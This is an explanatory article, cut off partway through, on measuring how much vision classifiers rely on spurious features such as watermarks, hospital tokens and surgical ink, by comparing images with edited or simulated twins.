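# Measuring the effect of spurious features on vision models with counterfactual image pairs

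## What comparing an image with its edited twin measures

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each of several labels, such as "horse" or "pneumonia". It learns from training images, and it can come to rely on anything in them that helps predict the label. A spurious feature is something visible in an image that tends to accompany a label but doesn't make the label correct. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review of the problem across several fields, lists background textures, watermarks, hospital identifiers and scanner properties among the examples. Different researchers call this problem shortcut learning, simplicity bias or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations,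 Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, observe that the groups using these names pursue the same goal but mostly cite their own members.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a source tag in a corner. One classifier, an older design based on statistical summaries called Fisher vectors, recognised horses with excellent accuracy on test pictures from the same collection. When the team cut the tag out of horse pictures, its score for "horse" fell markedly, while the output of the other classifier, a neural network, hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector classifier changed its label from "car" to "horse".

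Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the films were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the films from these two sites by hospital, without using the images, put a positive film above a negative one 86% of the time. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of these films, helped by the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. A pneumonia network trained on films from both sites ranked a positive film above a negative one 93.1% of the time on new films from those sites, but 81.5% of the time on films from Indiana. Reliance on hospital cues would produce such a drop. But Zech and colleagues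 edited no images, so their results don't show how much a token alone changes a pneumonia score. Measuring that requires changing the token and leaving the rest of the film unchanged.

### The procedure and the definition

The auditor keeps the model's weights and preprocessing fixed, then chooses a feature and a rule for adding or removing it, such as "paste this token, at this size, in the upper left corner". Applying the rule to an image gives a twin pair, two versions meant to differ only in whether the feature is present. The auditor runs both versions through the model and subtracts the output without the feature from the output with it, whether the edit added or removed the feature. The paired effect is the average of these differences over many pairs.

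Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, gave this quantity a formal definition. In their account a set of concepts (objects, background, lighting) produces an image I through some generation process g, and the classifier f turns the image into an output f(I). For a concept C that is either present or absent, the Causal Concept Effect is

CaCE(C, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

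Here E is an average, and "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting the concept to a value while leaving the other concepts as they were. Statisticians call this quantity the average treatment effect.

Without the "do", the formula becomes the observational gap, E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0], which is the average output on images with the feature minus the average on images without it. To show how this gap can differ from the causal effect, Goyal and colleagues describe a collection in which cars and bicycles often appear together, and a classifier that has still learned to recognise bicycles without using the cars. Its "bicycle" score will be higher on pictures with cars, because more of them contain bicycles, but editing the cars out would leave the score almost unchanged. The gap is therefore large and the causal effect close to zero. They also produced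 this pattern with synthetic images for which they knew the true effect.

The subscript g matters because pasting one fixed picture of a car onto street scenes is a much simpler process than the one that puts cars on streets, and the two may change a classifier's output by different amounts. Social scientists have met the same problem. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, discusses an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly assigned Black-sounding or White-sounding names to fictitious résumés. Employers called back 6.45% of the résumés with Black-sounding names and 9.65% of those with White-sounding names. The experiment gives a sound estimate of the effect of the name, and so of perceived race, but a critic may still object that the effect of actual race is different. Similarly, the effect of pasting a hospital token into an image may differ from the effect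 of a token that was there when the image was taken.

### Why a model allows what a drug trial does not

In a drug trial, each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it. The drug's effect on that patient is the difference between the two outcomes, but nobody can observe both. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Giving the same patient one treatment and then the other does not solve it because, as *Learning Representations for Counterfactual Inference* (2016) points out, the patient is no longer in exactly the same state. Randomised trials solve the problem only for groups, by making treated and untreated patients comparable on average.

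A frozen classifier retains nothing from the first image when it processes the second, and it always gives the same output for the same input. The order of the two runs therefore doesn't matter, and both Y(1) and Y(0) can be observed for every image. (Systems that sample their answers at random, as many vision-language models do, need repeated runs or a fixed random seed.) *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) lists what remains out of reach in causal inference because one outcome is always missing: the full distribution of individual effects, its variance, and the probability that a treatment harms. For a classifier, all of these can be calculated from the pair differences. If a watermark raises the score by 0.2 on half the images and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half, the average effect is zero, but a histogram of the differences shows that the watermark changes the score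 on every image.

The auditor observes the model's response to both images but assumes that the editing produced the image that would have existed without the feature. Goyal and colleagues similarly distinguish the step from image to output, a mechanism we can access directly, from the step from the world to the image, which may be very complex and only partly understood.

### Splitting the observational gap

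The relation between the gap and the paired effect follows from a line of algebra. Let D = 1 for images in which the feature already occurs and D = 0 for the others. An audit of unedited images supplies Y(1) only where D = 1 and Y(0) only where D = 0:

gap = E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]

Now subtract and add E[Y(0) | D = 1], the average output that the images with the feature would receive if someone took it out:

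gap = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + (E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0])

The first term is the effect of the feature on the images that have it. The second is the difference these images would show even without it. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls this kind of discrepancy between a predictive and a causal effect "selection bias". Its example is smoking and longevity, where people who choose to smoke may differ in health for other reasons.

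A hypothetical pneumonia classifier gives severe cases a score of 0.8 and mild cases 0.2 when the image has no hospital tag. Adding a tag raises either score by 0.10. Severe cases make up 80% of the tagged images and 20% of the untagged ones.

| Images | Share of severe cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged, as they are | 80% | 0.78 |
| The same images with the tag removed | 80% | 0.68 |
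| Untagged | 20% | 0.32 |

The middle row is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the last is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The observational gap is 0.78 − 0.32 = 0.46, of which 0.10 is the effect of the tag and 0.36 is due to case mix. Treating the whole gap as reliance on the tag would overstate that reliance more than fourfold. A classifier that ignored tags would still show a gap of 0.36.

Case mix can also hide an effect or reverse its sign. If the two shares are swapped, so that the tag sits mostly on mild cases, the gap becomes 0.42 − 0.68 = −0.26, although the tag still adds 0.10 to every score. The classic real example, also in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, compares two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a small puncture in 83%, yet surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Surgery had the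 lower overall rate because patients with large stones, who fare worse under either treatment, had surgery far more often. Comparing patients with similar stone sizes corrects the estimate. Comparing films of similar severity would do the same in the tag example, where severe films score 0.90 with the tag and 0.80 without it. This correction requires that severity was recorded and that the groups don't differ in anything else that affects the score.

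The measured effect also depends on which images the auditor edits. Suppose the tag adds only 0.05 to severe cases, which already score high, and 0.15 to mild ones. Removing it from the tagged images then gives a paired effect of 0.07, and inserting it into the untagged images gives 0.13. Each figure is correct for its own set of images, but only the first belongs in the split above.

### Which output to subtract

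So far the output has been a probability, which is the easiest scale to explain. But a score near 0 or 1 has little room to move closer to that limit. A score of 0.98, for example, can rise by only 0.02. The usual remedy is the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit. The choice of scale can determine whether a feature appears to affect two groups equally. In the tag example, the effect is 0.10 in probability for both mild and severe cases, but in logits the move from 0.2 to 0.3 is 0.54 and the move from 0.8 to 0.9 is 0.81.

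In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) measured changes in the predicted odds of COVID-19, p / (1 − p), whose logarithm is the logit. They swapped the left/right markers between COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays. A marker of the kind more common in positive images raised the odds, and the reverse swap lowered them. As a control, they also swapped random patches of the same size to measure how much swapping alone changes the output. Swapping the markers changed it significantly more.

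Other audits compare accuracy before and after an edit. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-HalBench*, asked vision-language models whether a given object was in a picture, then replaced another object that often accompanies it with one that seldom does, and asked again. LLaVA-NeXT-8B was right about the remaining object in 90.9% of cases before the edit and 86.4% after it, a drop of 4.5 percentage points. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, write the drop in accuracy as a net figure, the share of harmful flips (right before, wrong after) minus the share of corrections. The flip rate, the share of pairs on which the predicted label differs, adds these two shares and also includes changes from one wrong label to another. If editing 200 images turns 20 right answers wrong, 16 wrong answers right and 4 wrong answers into different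 wrong ones, accuracy falls by 2 percentage points and the flip rate is 20%.

Flip rates depend on where the scores lie relative to the decision threshold. The hospital tag raises scores of 0.2 to 0.3 and scores of 0.8 to 0.9, so it flips no labels at a threshold of 0.5 but flips every mild case at 0.25. A feature can therefore have a real effect even when the flip rate is zero. The change in probability or logit is the better default for measuring reliance, but flips matter when someone will act on the label.

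The denominator of a reported error rate matters too. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, a study of skin-cancer classifiers, pasting a coloured patch onto malignant images lowered the predicted probability of "malignant" by 0.4 on average. It also cut sensitivity, the share of malignant images that the classifier catches, from 0.886 to 0.191. The study also reports that 69.5% of the initially correct images became errors. But 0.886 − 0.695 is exactly 0.191, so the 69.5% is more likely a share of all malignant images. The share of initially correct images would then be about 78%.

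### Why pairs need fewer images

Pairing has no influence on the average difference: shuffle which edited image goes with which original, and the two means, and so their difference, stay as they were. What changes is the precision. Images vary a great deal in the score they receive, and in a twin pair most of that variation is common to both versions and drops out of the subtraction. If s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the scores with and without the feature, ρ the correlation between the two versions, and n the number of pairs, then

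standard error = √((s₁² + s₀² − 2ρs₁s₀) / n)

The term with ρ is zero for two independent groups of n images each. With a standard deviation of 0.3 on both sides and a correlation of 0.95, 200 pairs give a standard error of √(2 × 0.09 × 0.05 / 200), or about 0.007. Two independent groups of 200 images give a standard error of √(2 × 0.09 / 200) = 0.03, and each group would need 4,000 images to match the precision of the pairs. An effect of 0.02 would be about three standard errors from zero in the paired design, but less than one with independent groups of 200.

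Evaluators of language models use the same formula when two models answer the same questions, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the gain as a "free" reduction in variance. The size of the reduction depends on the correlation ρ, which should stay high after a small local edit but may not if the whole picture changes. When both sides have the same standard deviation, pairing leaves a fraction 1 − ρ of the unpaired variance. That fraction is 0.05 in the example above, but 0.20 at a correlation of 0.8, where the same precision takes four times as many pairs. Several edits of one photograph are also not independent. Xu and colleagues made 1,387 edited images from 757 originals, and the standard error in such a design should treat the original as the unit.

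A small standard error doesn't show that the edit is good. If pasting leaves a hard edge that raises every score by 0.03, the average will include that 0.03, and adding more pairs will reduce the standard error but not this bias.

### Counterfactual explanations are a different tool

The literature also uses "counterfactual image" for a counterfactual explanation, which *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) defines as a manipulated version of an image to which the classifier assigns a desired different label. With a twin pair, the auditor chooses the edit in advance and measures the classifier's response, if there is any, whereas methods for counterfactual explanation start with the desired label and search for an edit that produces it. Most of them also look for a small edit. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026),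 for example, starts from an X-ray or scan that the classifier labels healthy and inserts material from similar images until the label changes to "diseased", aiming to insert as little as possible.

Such a search is good at finding features that nobody had thought of. If the edit that changes the label alters a watermark and leaves the horse alone, the model may rely on the watermark. The search doesn't measure average reliance, because every successful search flips the label by construction and the edit differs from image to image. Searching and then editing by hand works well, and DeGrave and colleagues did roughly this. They first trained generative networks to make COVID-negative X-rays resemble positive ones and vice versa, and noticed that these networks often added or removed the left-right markers. Then they swapped the markers by hand and measured how the odds changed.

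### What the causal reading requires

The auditor must run the same model, with the same weights and preprocessing, on both images. The edit must change only the chosen feature, because the average would include the effect of any other change. The inserted feature must also represent the feature of interest. Zech and colleagues found that nearly three quarters of the regions in a sample of NIH X-rays were each enough to identify the hospital, so pasting in a metal token would test the model's reliance on tokens but not on most other traces of the hospital.

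## Synthetic images in which the true effect is known

A program that generates images can draw the same image again with one setting changed, which gives an exact counterfactual pair. The difference in a vision model's output between the two images is the true effect of that change for that program. Researchers can then compare the true effect with the estimate from a method that has no access to the program. This check isn't possible with edited photographs, because nobody knows what the camera would have recorded without the feature.

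Goyal and colleagues ran tests of this kind in the paper that defined the Causal Concept Effect. They compared the true effect with the observational gap, two estimates based on generated images, and an older score called TCAV. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, still uses the Causal Concept Effect as the quantity to estimate.

### Coloured bars and pasted objects

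In the simplest data, each image shows a single bar, horizontal or vertical, red or green. A small network of three fully connected layers learns to classify the orientation, and colour is the feature under test. Goyal and colleagues varied how often each colour went with each orientation. In their 60/40 set, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red, and in the 99/1 set the shares were 99% and 1%. To compute the true effect, they switched the colour of the bar in each test image, subtracted the "horizontal" score for the green version from the score for the red version, and averaged the differences.

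For their more natural images, Goyal and colleagues cut an object out of a COCO photograph and pasted it onto scenes from Miniplaces. The class is the kind of scene, and the feature is the pasted object. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) describes the original dataset, whose 100,000 images cover every combination of ten object classes and ten scene classes. Its builders pasted each object at a random place and left out scenes that already contained such objects. Goyal and colleagues used only one object, always at the same size and in the same place.

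When they chose two scene types at random, the network could often tell the scenes apart so easily that it didn't use the object, and the true effect was zero. They therefore chose the most easily confused pair, bathroom and shower, and fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network, to separate the two. Because they picked this pair to produce large effects, the large effects below don't indicate how often networks rely on objects of this kind.

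The table gives the results from the 2019 version of the paper, ordered by true effect. The output is the score for "horizontal" or "bathroom".

| Images | Share with the feature in each class | True effect | Observational gap | Two generated images | Original and generated twin | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.000 | 0.213 | at most 0.021 | at most 0.021 | 0.766 |
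| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.395 | 0.699 | 0.444 | 0.041 | 0.968 |
| Bars | 98% / 2% | 0.476 | 0.987 | 0.491 | 0.262 | 0.967 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.585 | 1.000 | 0.592 | 0.304 | 1.000 |
| Scenes | 60% / 40% | 0.077 | 0.150 | 0.069 | 0.055 | 0.750 |
| Scenes | 99% / 50% | 0.226 | 0.365 | 0.173 | 0.199 | 1.000 |
| Scenes | 95% / 5% | 0.489 | 0.639 | 0.484 | 0.546 | 1.000 |
| Scenes | 98% / 2% | 0.584 | 0.711 | 0.520 | 0.557 | 1.000 |
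| Scenes | 99% / 1% | 0.611 | 0.741 | 0.542 | 0.566 | 1.000 |

A February 2020 revision gives somewhat different figures for bathroom versus shower. The true effect was 0.13 and the gap was 0.23 when the object and the scene were weakly linked, and 0.694 and 0.841 when the link was strong. The revision also adds Colored-MNIST, which uses handwritten digits instead of bars. Colour is again the feature, so recolouring a digit produces its twin.

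The pasted object has the same hard edges in every training and test image that contains it, so the edges are part of the feature. On an ordinary photograph they would be an edit artefact, an unintended change introduced by the editing, because an object that was in front of the camera has no such edges. The experiment therefore gives a true effect for pasted objects and avoids the main difficulty of pasting them onto photographs.

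### Why the observational gap runs high

The gap exceeds the true effect in every row. In the 60/40 bars, nearly all of the excess comes from the mix of orientations. If the two orientations are equally common, 60% of the red bars are horizontal and 40% of the green ones are. A network that ignored colour and scored every horizontal bar 1 and every vertical bar 0 would therefore average 0.6 on red bars and 0.4 on green ones, a gap of 0.20. The measured gap was 0.213. The same kind of case mix inflated the gap for the hypothetical hospital tag.

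In the 99/1 set, a network that used only orientation would have a gap of 0.98, and one that used only colour would have a gap of 1.00, so the gap on unedited images barely distinguishes them. Recolouring does distinguish them, because it turns almost every red horizontal bar into a green horizontal one, a combination that makes up only 1% of the horizontal bars in the data. The true effect of 0.585 shows that this network used both cues.

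The gap can also rank networks wrongly. Within each dataset it rises with the true effect, but this is because a stronger link between feature and label raised both numbers. Goyal and colleagues also describe a set of bars in which 90% of the horizontal ones and 10% of the vertical ones were red. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour and the true effect was zero. They don't report the gap for this set, but for an accurate network it would be about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. That is more than the 0.699 measured in the 99/50 set, where colour did have an effect of 0.395, so ranking the two networks by their gaps would wrongly show the first as more reliant on colour.

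The observational estimate in these experiments is also the crudest one available. In the bars data, orientation is the only thing that differs systematically between red and green images, and it is on record as the class label. Comparing red with green bars within each orientation, and then averaging over the two orientations, should recover the true effect without any editing. Goyal and colleagues give the general formula for this correction, known as backdoor adjustment:

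E[f(I) | do(C₀ = c₀)] = Σ_c E[f(I) | C₀ = c₀, C = c] · p(c)

Here C₀ is the feature under test, C is all the other concepts, and p(c) is how common each combination of them is. C has to be complete, which nobody can guarantee for photographs. Even in the bars data, an estimate from the formula would rely on few examples in the 99/1 set, where only ten of the 1,000 horizontal bars are green. But the table compares exact pairs with an uncorrected gap, so it doesn't show how a well-adjusted observational audit would have done.

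### Why the TCAV scores are on another scale

The last column measures something different from the others, so its score of 0.766 for a colour that has no effect is not necessarily the worst result. It comes from TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* as a way to test a network for a concept that the user defines by examples. The user collects pictures that show the concept and random pictures for contrast, and records how one layer of the network responds to each. A linear classifier then separates the two sets of responses, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary represents the concept. For each image of a class, the method calculates whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the class's logit. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which it would.

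The TCAV score runs from 0 to 1 and is neutral at 0.5, while the causal effect runs from −1 to 1 and is neutral at 0. A TCAV score of 1.000 means that the step raises the logit on every image, however slightly. Kim and colleagues point out that only the sign of the change counts and that one could use a measure that includes its size. When the network is already nearly certain, a small rise in the logit may also leave the probability almost unchanged, so a high TCAV score and a causal effect of zero can both be correct, and the difference between them is not a meaningful error.

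In the table, TCAV gave 1.000 for four scene settings whose true effects ranged from 0.226 to 0.611, so it was no help in judging the size of an effect. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) analyses another problem, which occurs close to the neutral point. If a concept has almost no influence, the calculated sensitivities lie near zero and small random errors flip their signs. More example pictures make the concept direction more stable, but the score may stay just as variable. Kim and colleagues had proposed repeating the calculation, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and testing whether the scores differ from 0.5. This guards against meaningless concepts, but the score still doesn't measure the size of an effect.

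### Estimating the effect with generated images

Auditors usually have a collection of images but no program that draws them. Goyal and colleagues proposed training a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE) as a substitute for the program. A VAE has two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image, its class label and a label for the feature, and compresses them into a distribution over short lists of numbers. The decoder takes one such list, called z, and the two labels, and produces an image. After training, the auditor can keep z and the class label fixed and change the feature label to get an image that should differ only in the feature.

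The VAE provides two estimates of the effect. Dec-CaCE needs only the decoder. The auditor draws z at random, decodes it once with the feature and once without it, and subtracts the classifier's outputs. EncDec-CaCE starts from an existing image. The encoder supplies its z, the decoder uses that z to produce a second image with the opposite feature label, and the auditor compares the classifier's outputs on the two images.

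On the bars, comparing two generated images gave estimates close to the true effect, 0.592 against a true value of 0.585 in the 99/1 set and 0.444 against 0.395 in the 99/50 set. Comparing the original with a generated twin gave 0.304 and 0.041 in the same two sets. An auditor who had only the 0.041 would have concluded that the network hardly used colour, although the true effect was almost ten times as large.

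In the 99/1 set, comparing originals with their generated twins gave only about half the true effect. A constant shift in score from decoding can't explain this. Generated images tend to differ from originals in ways unrelated to the feature, such as blur, and the classifier may respond to the difference. Suppose that decoding alone shifts the score by δ and that the true effect is τ. Comparing an original that has the feature with a generated twin that lacks it gives τ − δ, and an original without the feature gives τ + δ. The two kinds of original are equally common in the 99/1 set, so the shifts cancel. Perhaps z kept some trace of the original colour, so that changing the label only partly changed the bar. A z drawn at random carries no such trace, which would explain why the estimate was better when both images were generated.

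The pattern didn't hold in the scenes, where comparing originals with generated twins was the more accurate method in three of the five settings. In the 95/5 set it overestimated the effect, giving 0.546 when the true value was 0.489. It underestimated the effect again when Goyal and colleagues trained VAEs to produce the classifier's internal representation of an image instead of its pixels, which is an easier task because the representation has fewer dimensions. With these VAEs, in the 99/50 scenes, comparing originals with generated twins gave 0.082 and comparing two generated versions gave 0.152, when the true effect was 0.226. So comparing an original with a generated twin may be accurate or may miss most of the effect, and the auditor can't tell which from the estimate alone.

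Comparing two generated images measures the effect only on images that the VAE draws at random. An auditor who wants to know the effect on particular photographs, such as the ones that the classifier got wrong, needs the method that starts from an existing image.

### Two checks that need no true value

Without a simulator, an auditor can still test the estimates in cases where the answer is obvious. Goyal and colleagues suggest two such checks. The positive check uses the class itself as the concept. If the classifier is reasonably accurate, changing an image from one class to another should change the classifier's output a lot, and a small estimate means that the VAE has not captured what the class looks like. The null check uses a dummy concept that the auditor assigns to each image at random, with probability 0.5. Since the dummy can't affect the classifier, its estimated effect should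 be close to zero.

In the 2020 revision, the positive check gave 0.152 out of a possible 0.2, and the dummy gave 0.003. These are good results, but Goyal and colleagues warn that passing the checks doesn't show that an estimate is correct, while failing them suggests that it is badly wrong. The dummy is an especially easy case because it is assigned at random, so it isn't correlated with anything else in the image that the VAE could confuse it with. The null check doesn't test harder cases, such as a watermark that appears mostly on one class.

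The revision also includes an experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. These are photographs rather than images drawn by a program, so the true effect is unknown. Goyal and colleagues instead took their reference value from StarGAN, another generative network that edits faces. If the VAE and StarGAN agree, the result doesn't depend on which of the two made the edits, but both could make the same unintended change to the face.

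### Simulated brain scans

Bars and pasted cut-outs look little like medical scans. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* (Stanley, Souza and colleagues, 2023) describes Simulated Bias in Artificial Medical Images (SimBA), a tool that generates three-dimensional brain scans by deforming a template of an average brain. The deformations come from statistical models of 50 real scans. One deformation changes the whole brain to create an individual "subject", another changes a small region to represent the disease, and a third can change a further region to create a spurious feature. The user decides which scans receive the spurious feature.

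The team simulated 2,002 subjects and made three copies of the dataset with the same subjects and disease changes. One copy had no spurious feature, one had it next to the disease region, and one had it in the opposite half of the brain. In the two copies with the feature, it appeared in 70% of subjects with the disease and 30% of those without. The team then trained the same network on each copy from the same starting weights. Comparing the results shows how the feature's presence in the training data changes what the network learns, whereas the paired effect concerns a finished model.

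In the copy with the nearby feature, the network detected a larger share of diseased scans in the group with the feature than in the group without it. This gap was 22 percentage points larger than in the copy without the feature, and the gap in false alarm rates was 20 points larger. When the feature was in the other half of the brain, the increases were 17 and 12 points.

A common remedy for unequal performance is to train a separate network for each group. When Stanley and colleagues tried this, the share of diseased scans detected differed by almost 23 percentage points between the networks, even in the copy of the data where no scan had the spurious feature. The difference arose because the groups' training data had unequal shares of diseased subjects. With real scans, someone comparing the two groups could easily have wrongly attributed the difference to the feature.

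At the MICCAI conference on medical imaging in 2025, a study used SimBA to grade image generators. Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues, in *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*, took one slice from each simulated brain, with and without a local change of shape. They trained two generators, MACAW and HVAE, to add the change to a slice that lacked it, and compared the result with the exact twin from SimBA. Let z be the true difference between the two slices, pixel by pixel, and z̃ the difference that the generator produced. The study defines two numbers:

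E = (z̃ · z) / ‖z‖²  and  A = √(‖z̃‖² − (E‖z‖)²)

Effectiveness (E) is the fraction of the intended change that the generator made, ideally 1. Amplification (A) is the size of its other changes, ideally 0. If the true edit changes one pixel by 10, and the generator changes that pixel by 9 and another by 4, then E is 0.9 and A is 4.

HVAE did better on both. Its values of E were mostly close to 1, while MACAW's varied more widely and MACAW also altered other parts of the brain. The study then trained a classifier to recognise the change and counted how often it found the change in the generated images, which is the usual check when no exact twin exists. The classifier found the change in every true twin, in 98.0% of MACAW's images and in 83.9% of HVAE's. It therefore wrongly ranked MACAW above HVAE, and it missed the change in some HVAE images where the change was almost exactly right.

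A classifier alone may not be enough to validate generated twins. E and A describe pixels, but the audited model may react strongly to a small stray change or not at all to a large one, so a generator with a low A could still distort the paired effect. Goyal and colleagues tested the effect itself, which is more direct for an audit but doesn't show where in the image an error comes from.

Even a simulator can't always change one feature without changing others. *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI* (Libert-Scott, Stanley et al., 2026), a successor to SimBA, sets the volume of a chosen brain region to a target value. The average error was between 0.3% and 2.66%, depending on the region, and the unintended changes to other regions averaged between 0.034 and 0.397 millilitres. Some change of this kind is unavoidable, since a region that grows inside a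 skull of fixed size must displace its neighbours, so for such features what counts as "the same scan without the change" is partly a matter of definition.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to hospital scans. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, argues that SimBA can produce only local deformations and simple intensity artefacts, while real scans contain many biases that interact. Stanley and colleagues also say that their simulated groups don't represent real populations and that the results are unlikely to apply directly to models built on real data.

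### Rendered scenes and the step to photographs

Game engines and 3D graphics software can produce images that look much more like photographs. *PUG* (2023), a family of datasets from Meta built with the Unreal Engine, includes 215,040 pictures of animals, one for every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera orientations. Every animal appears equally often on every background, so the pictures with a given background contain the same mix of animals as the pictures without it. The observational gap therefore equals the paired effect. The two differ on photographs because photographs lack this balance.

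Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) used rendered scenes in *3DB* to test whether a network relied on coffee to recognise coffee mugs. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had recognised a mug less often when its inside was visible. They suspected that it relied on coffee because mugs in ImageNet usually contain it. They rendered the same mug from the same viewpoints and changed only the mixture of water, milk and coffee in it. The predicted label stayed the same for all mixtures at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. "Coffee mug" was the most likely prediction with coffee inside, and adding water shifted the predictions towards "bucket".

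The experiment is convincing evidence that the liquid affects the prediction, but the 20.7% figure should be interpreted with caution. A viewpoint counts as unstable if any mixture changes the label, so testing more mixtures can lower the figure but not raise it. The network also recognised this mug only 13.4% of the time on a plain white background, compared with 42.0% for the mugs in ImageNet's validation photographs. When no label scores clearly higher than the others, a slight change in the scores can change the prediction.

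A second experiment shows that full control over a scene isn't enough to identify why a change affects accuracy. Leclerc and colleagues placed the mug in 408 surroundings. Accuracy was highest against skies, fields and mountains and lowest indoors and in cities, although they had expected it to be highest in places where mugs are common. The likely reason is that indoor scenes are cluttered, and accuracy did fall as the number of edges in the background rose. Swapping a kitchen for a meadow changes both the context and the amount of clutter, so the rendered pair gives the exact effect of the swap but doesn't show how much of it is due to context.

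Leclerc and colleagues also checked their simulated results against photographs of real scenes, which most work of this kind does not do. For each of a set of physical objects, they chose five rendered scenes that the network had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified. They rebuilt these scenes in a real room and photographed them. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Agreement was higher for a bowl, a mug and a sandal than for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, whose reflections are difficult to render.

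That is well above the 50% that guessing would give when half the scenes are labelled correctly, and it supports using renderings to find weaknesses. A paired effect requires both versions to match, which would happen in about 72% of pairs if mismatches occurred independently at the same rate. The check also recorded only whether the label was right, so it doesn't show whether changing the liquid would move the score by the same amount in a photograph of a real mug.

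## Features drawn, pasted or printed onto real photographs

To add a feature to a photograph of a real scene, an auditor can place it in the scene and take a second photograph, or edit the first one digitally. The second photograph captures the feature's real texture and shadow, but the light or camera angle may change between shots. A digital edit leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, but the added feature may not look like the real one.

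### Ink and scale bars on skin lesions

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they cut it out, so ink can become a spurious feature for a program that looks for melanoma. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 magnified images of skin lesions. They used 130 pigmented lesions (23 melanomas and 107 benign moles). According to the abstract, the team photographed the same lesions in sequence with and without ink from a surgical marker. For a third set, they cropped the images by hand to remove the ink.

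In the table, sensitivity is again the share of malignant cases that the network caught, and specificity is the share of moles it correctly cleared. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen mole. False alarms are the moles that the network did not clear, so they follow from the specificity.

| Image set | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | False alarms among 107 moles |
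|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 | 17 |
| Marked with ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 | 58 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 | 3 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms. Sensitivity could barely rise, since the network had already caught 22 of the 23 melanomas. The fall in AUC looks mild by comparison, possibly because every lesion in the marked set has ink. If ink raises the scores of moles and melanomas by similar amounts, their ranking stays much the same while many moles cross the fixed threshold. In a clinic where only some lesions have ink, the ranking would probably suffer more, because marked moles would also be ranked against unmarked melanomas.

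The title's word "association" would suit a comparison of marked and unmarked lesions from clinical files, because doctors tend to mark the lesions that worry them. Here the same network classified each lesion with and without markings, so case mix can't explain the difference. The two photographs may have differed in focus or lighting, and photographing the unmarked lesions twice would show how much that matters. But the ink is by far the likelier cause, because differences in the photographs would have to produce 41 extra false alarms among 107 moles, and heat maps of the network's sensitivity also pointed to the blue markings. It is less clear why the network had learned to respond to the ink. Winkler and colleagues suggest that markings were more common on melanomas in the training images, but their experiment didn't test this.

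The cropped set is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of the ink. Specificity was 51.4 percentage points higher in the cropped images than in the marked ones, but also 13.1 points higher than in the unmarked images, which had no ink to remove. Cropping therefore also raises specificity in some other way, perhaps by removing surrounding skin or making the lesion fill more of the frame. The 38.3-point difference between the unmarked and marked sets is a better estimate of the ink's effect.

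The group switched to digital edits for its next study. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) superimposed scale bars, the small rulers that show a lesion's size, on images of 130 lesions, again 23 melanomas and 107 moles. They used six bars from different manufacturers and kept one set of images without a bar, for a total of 910 images. They tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images.

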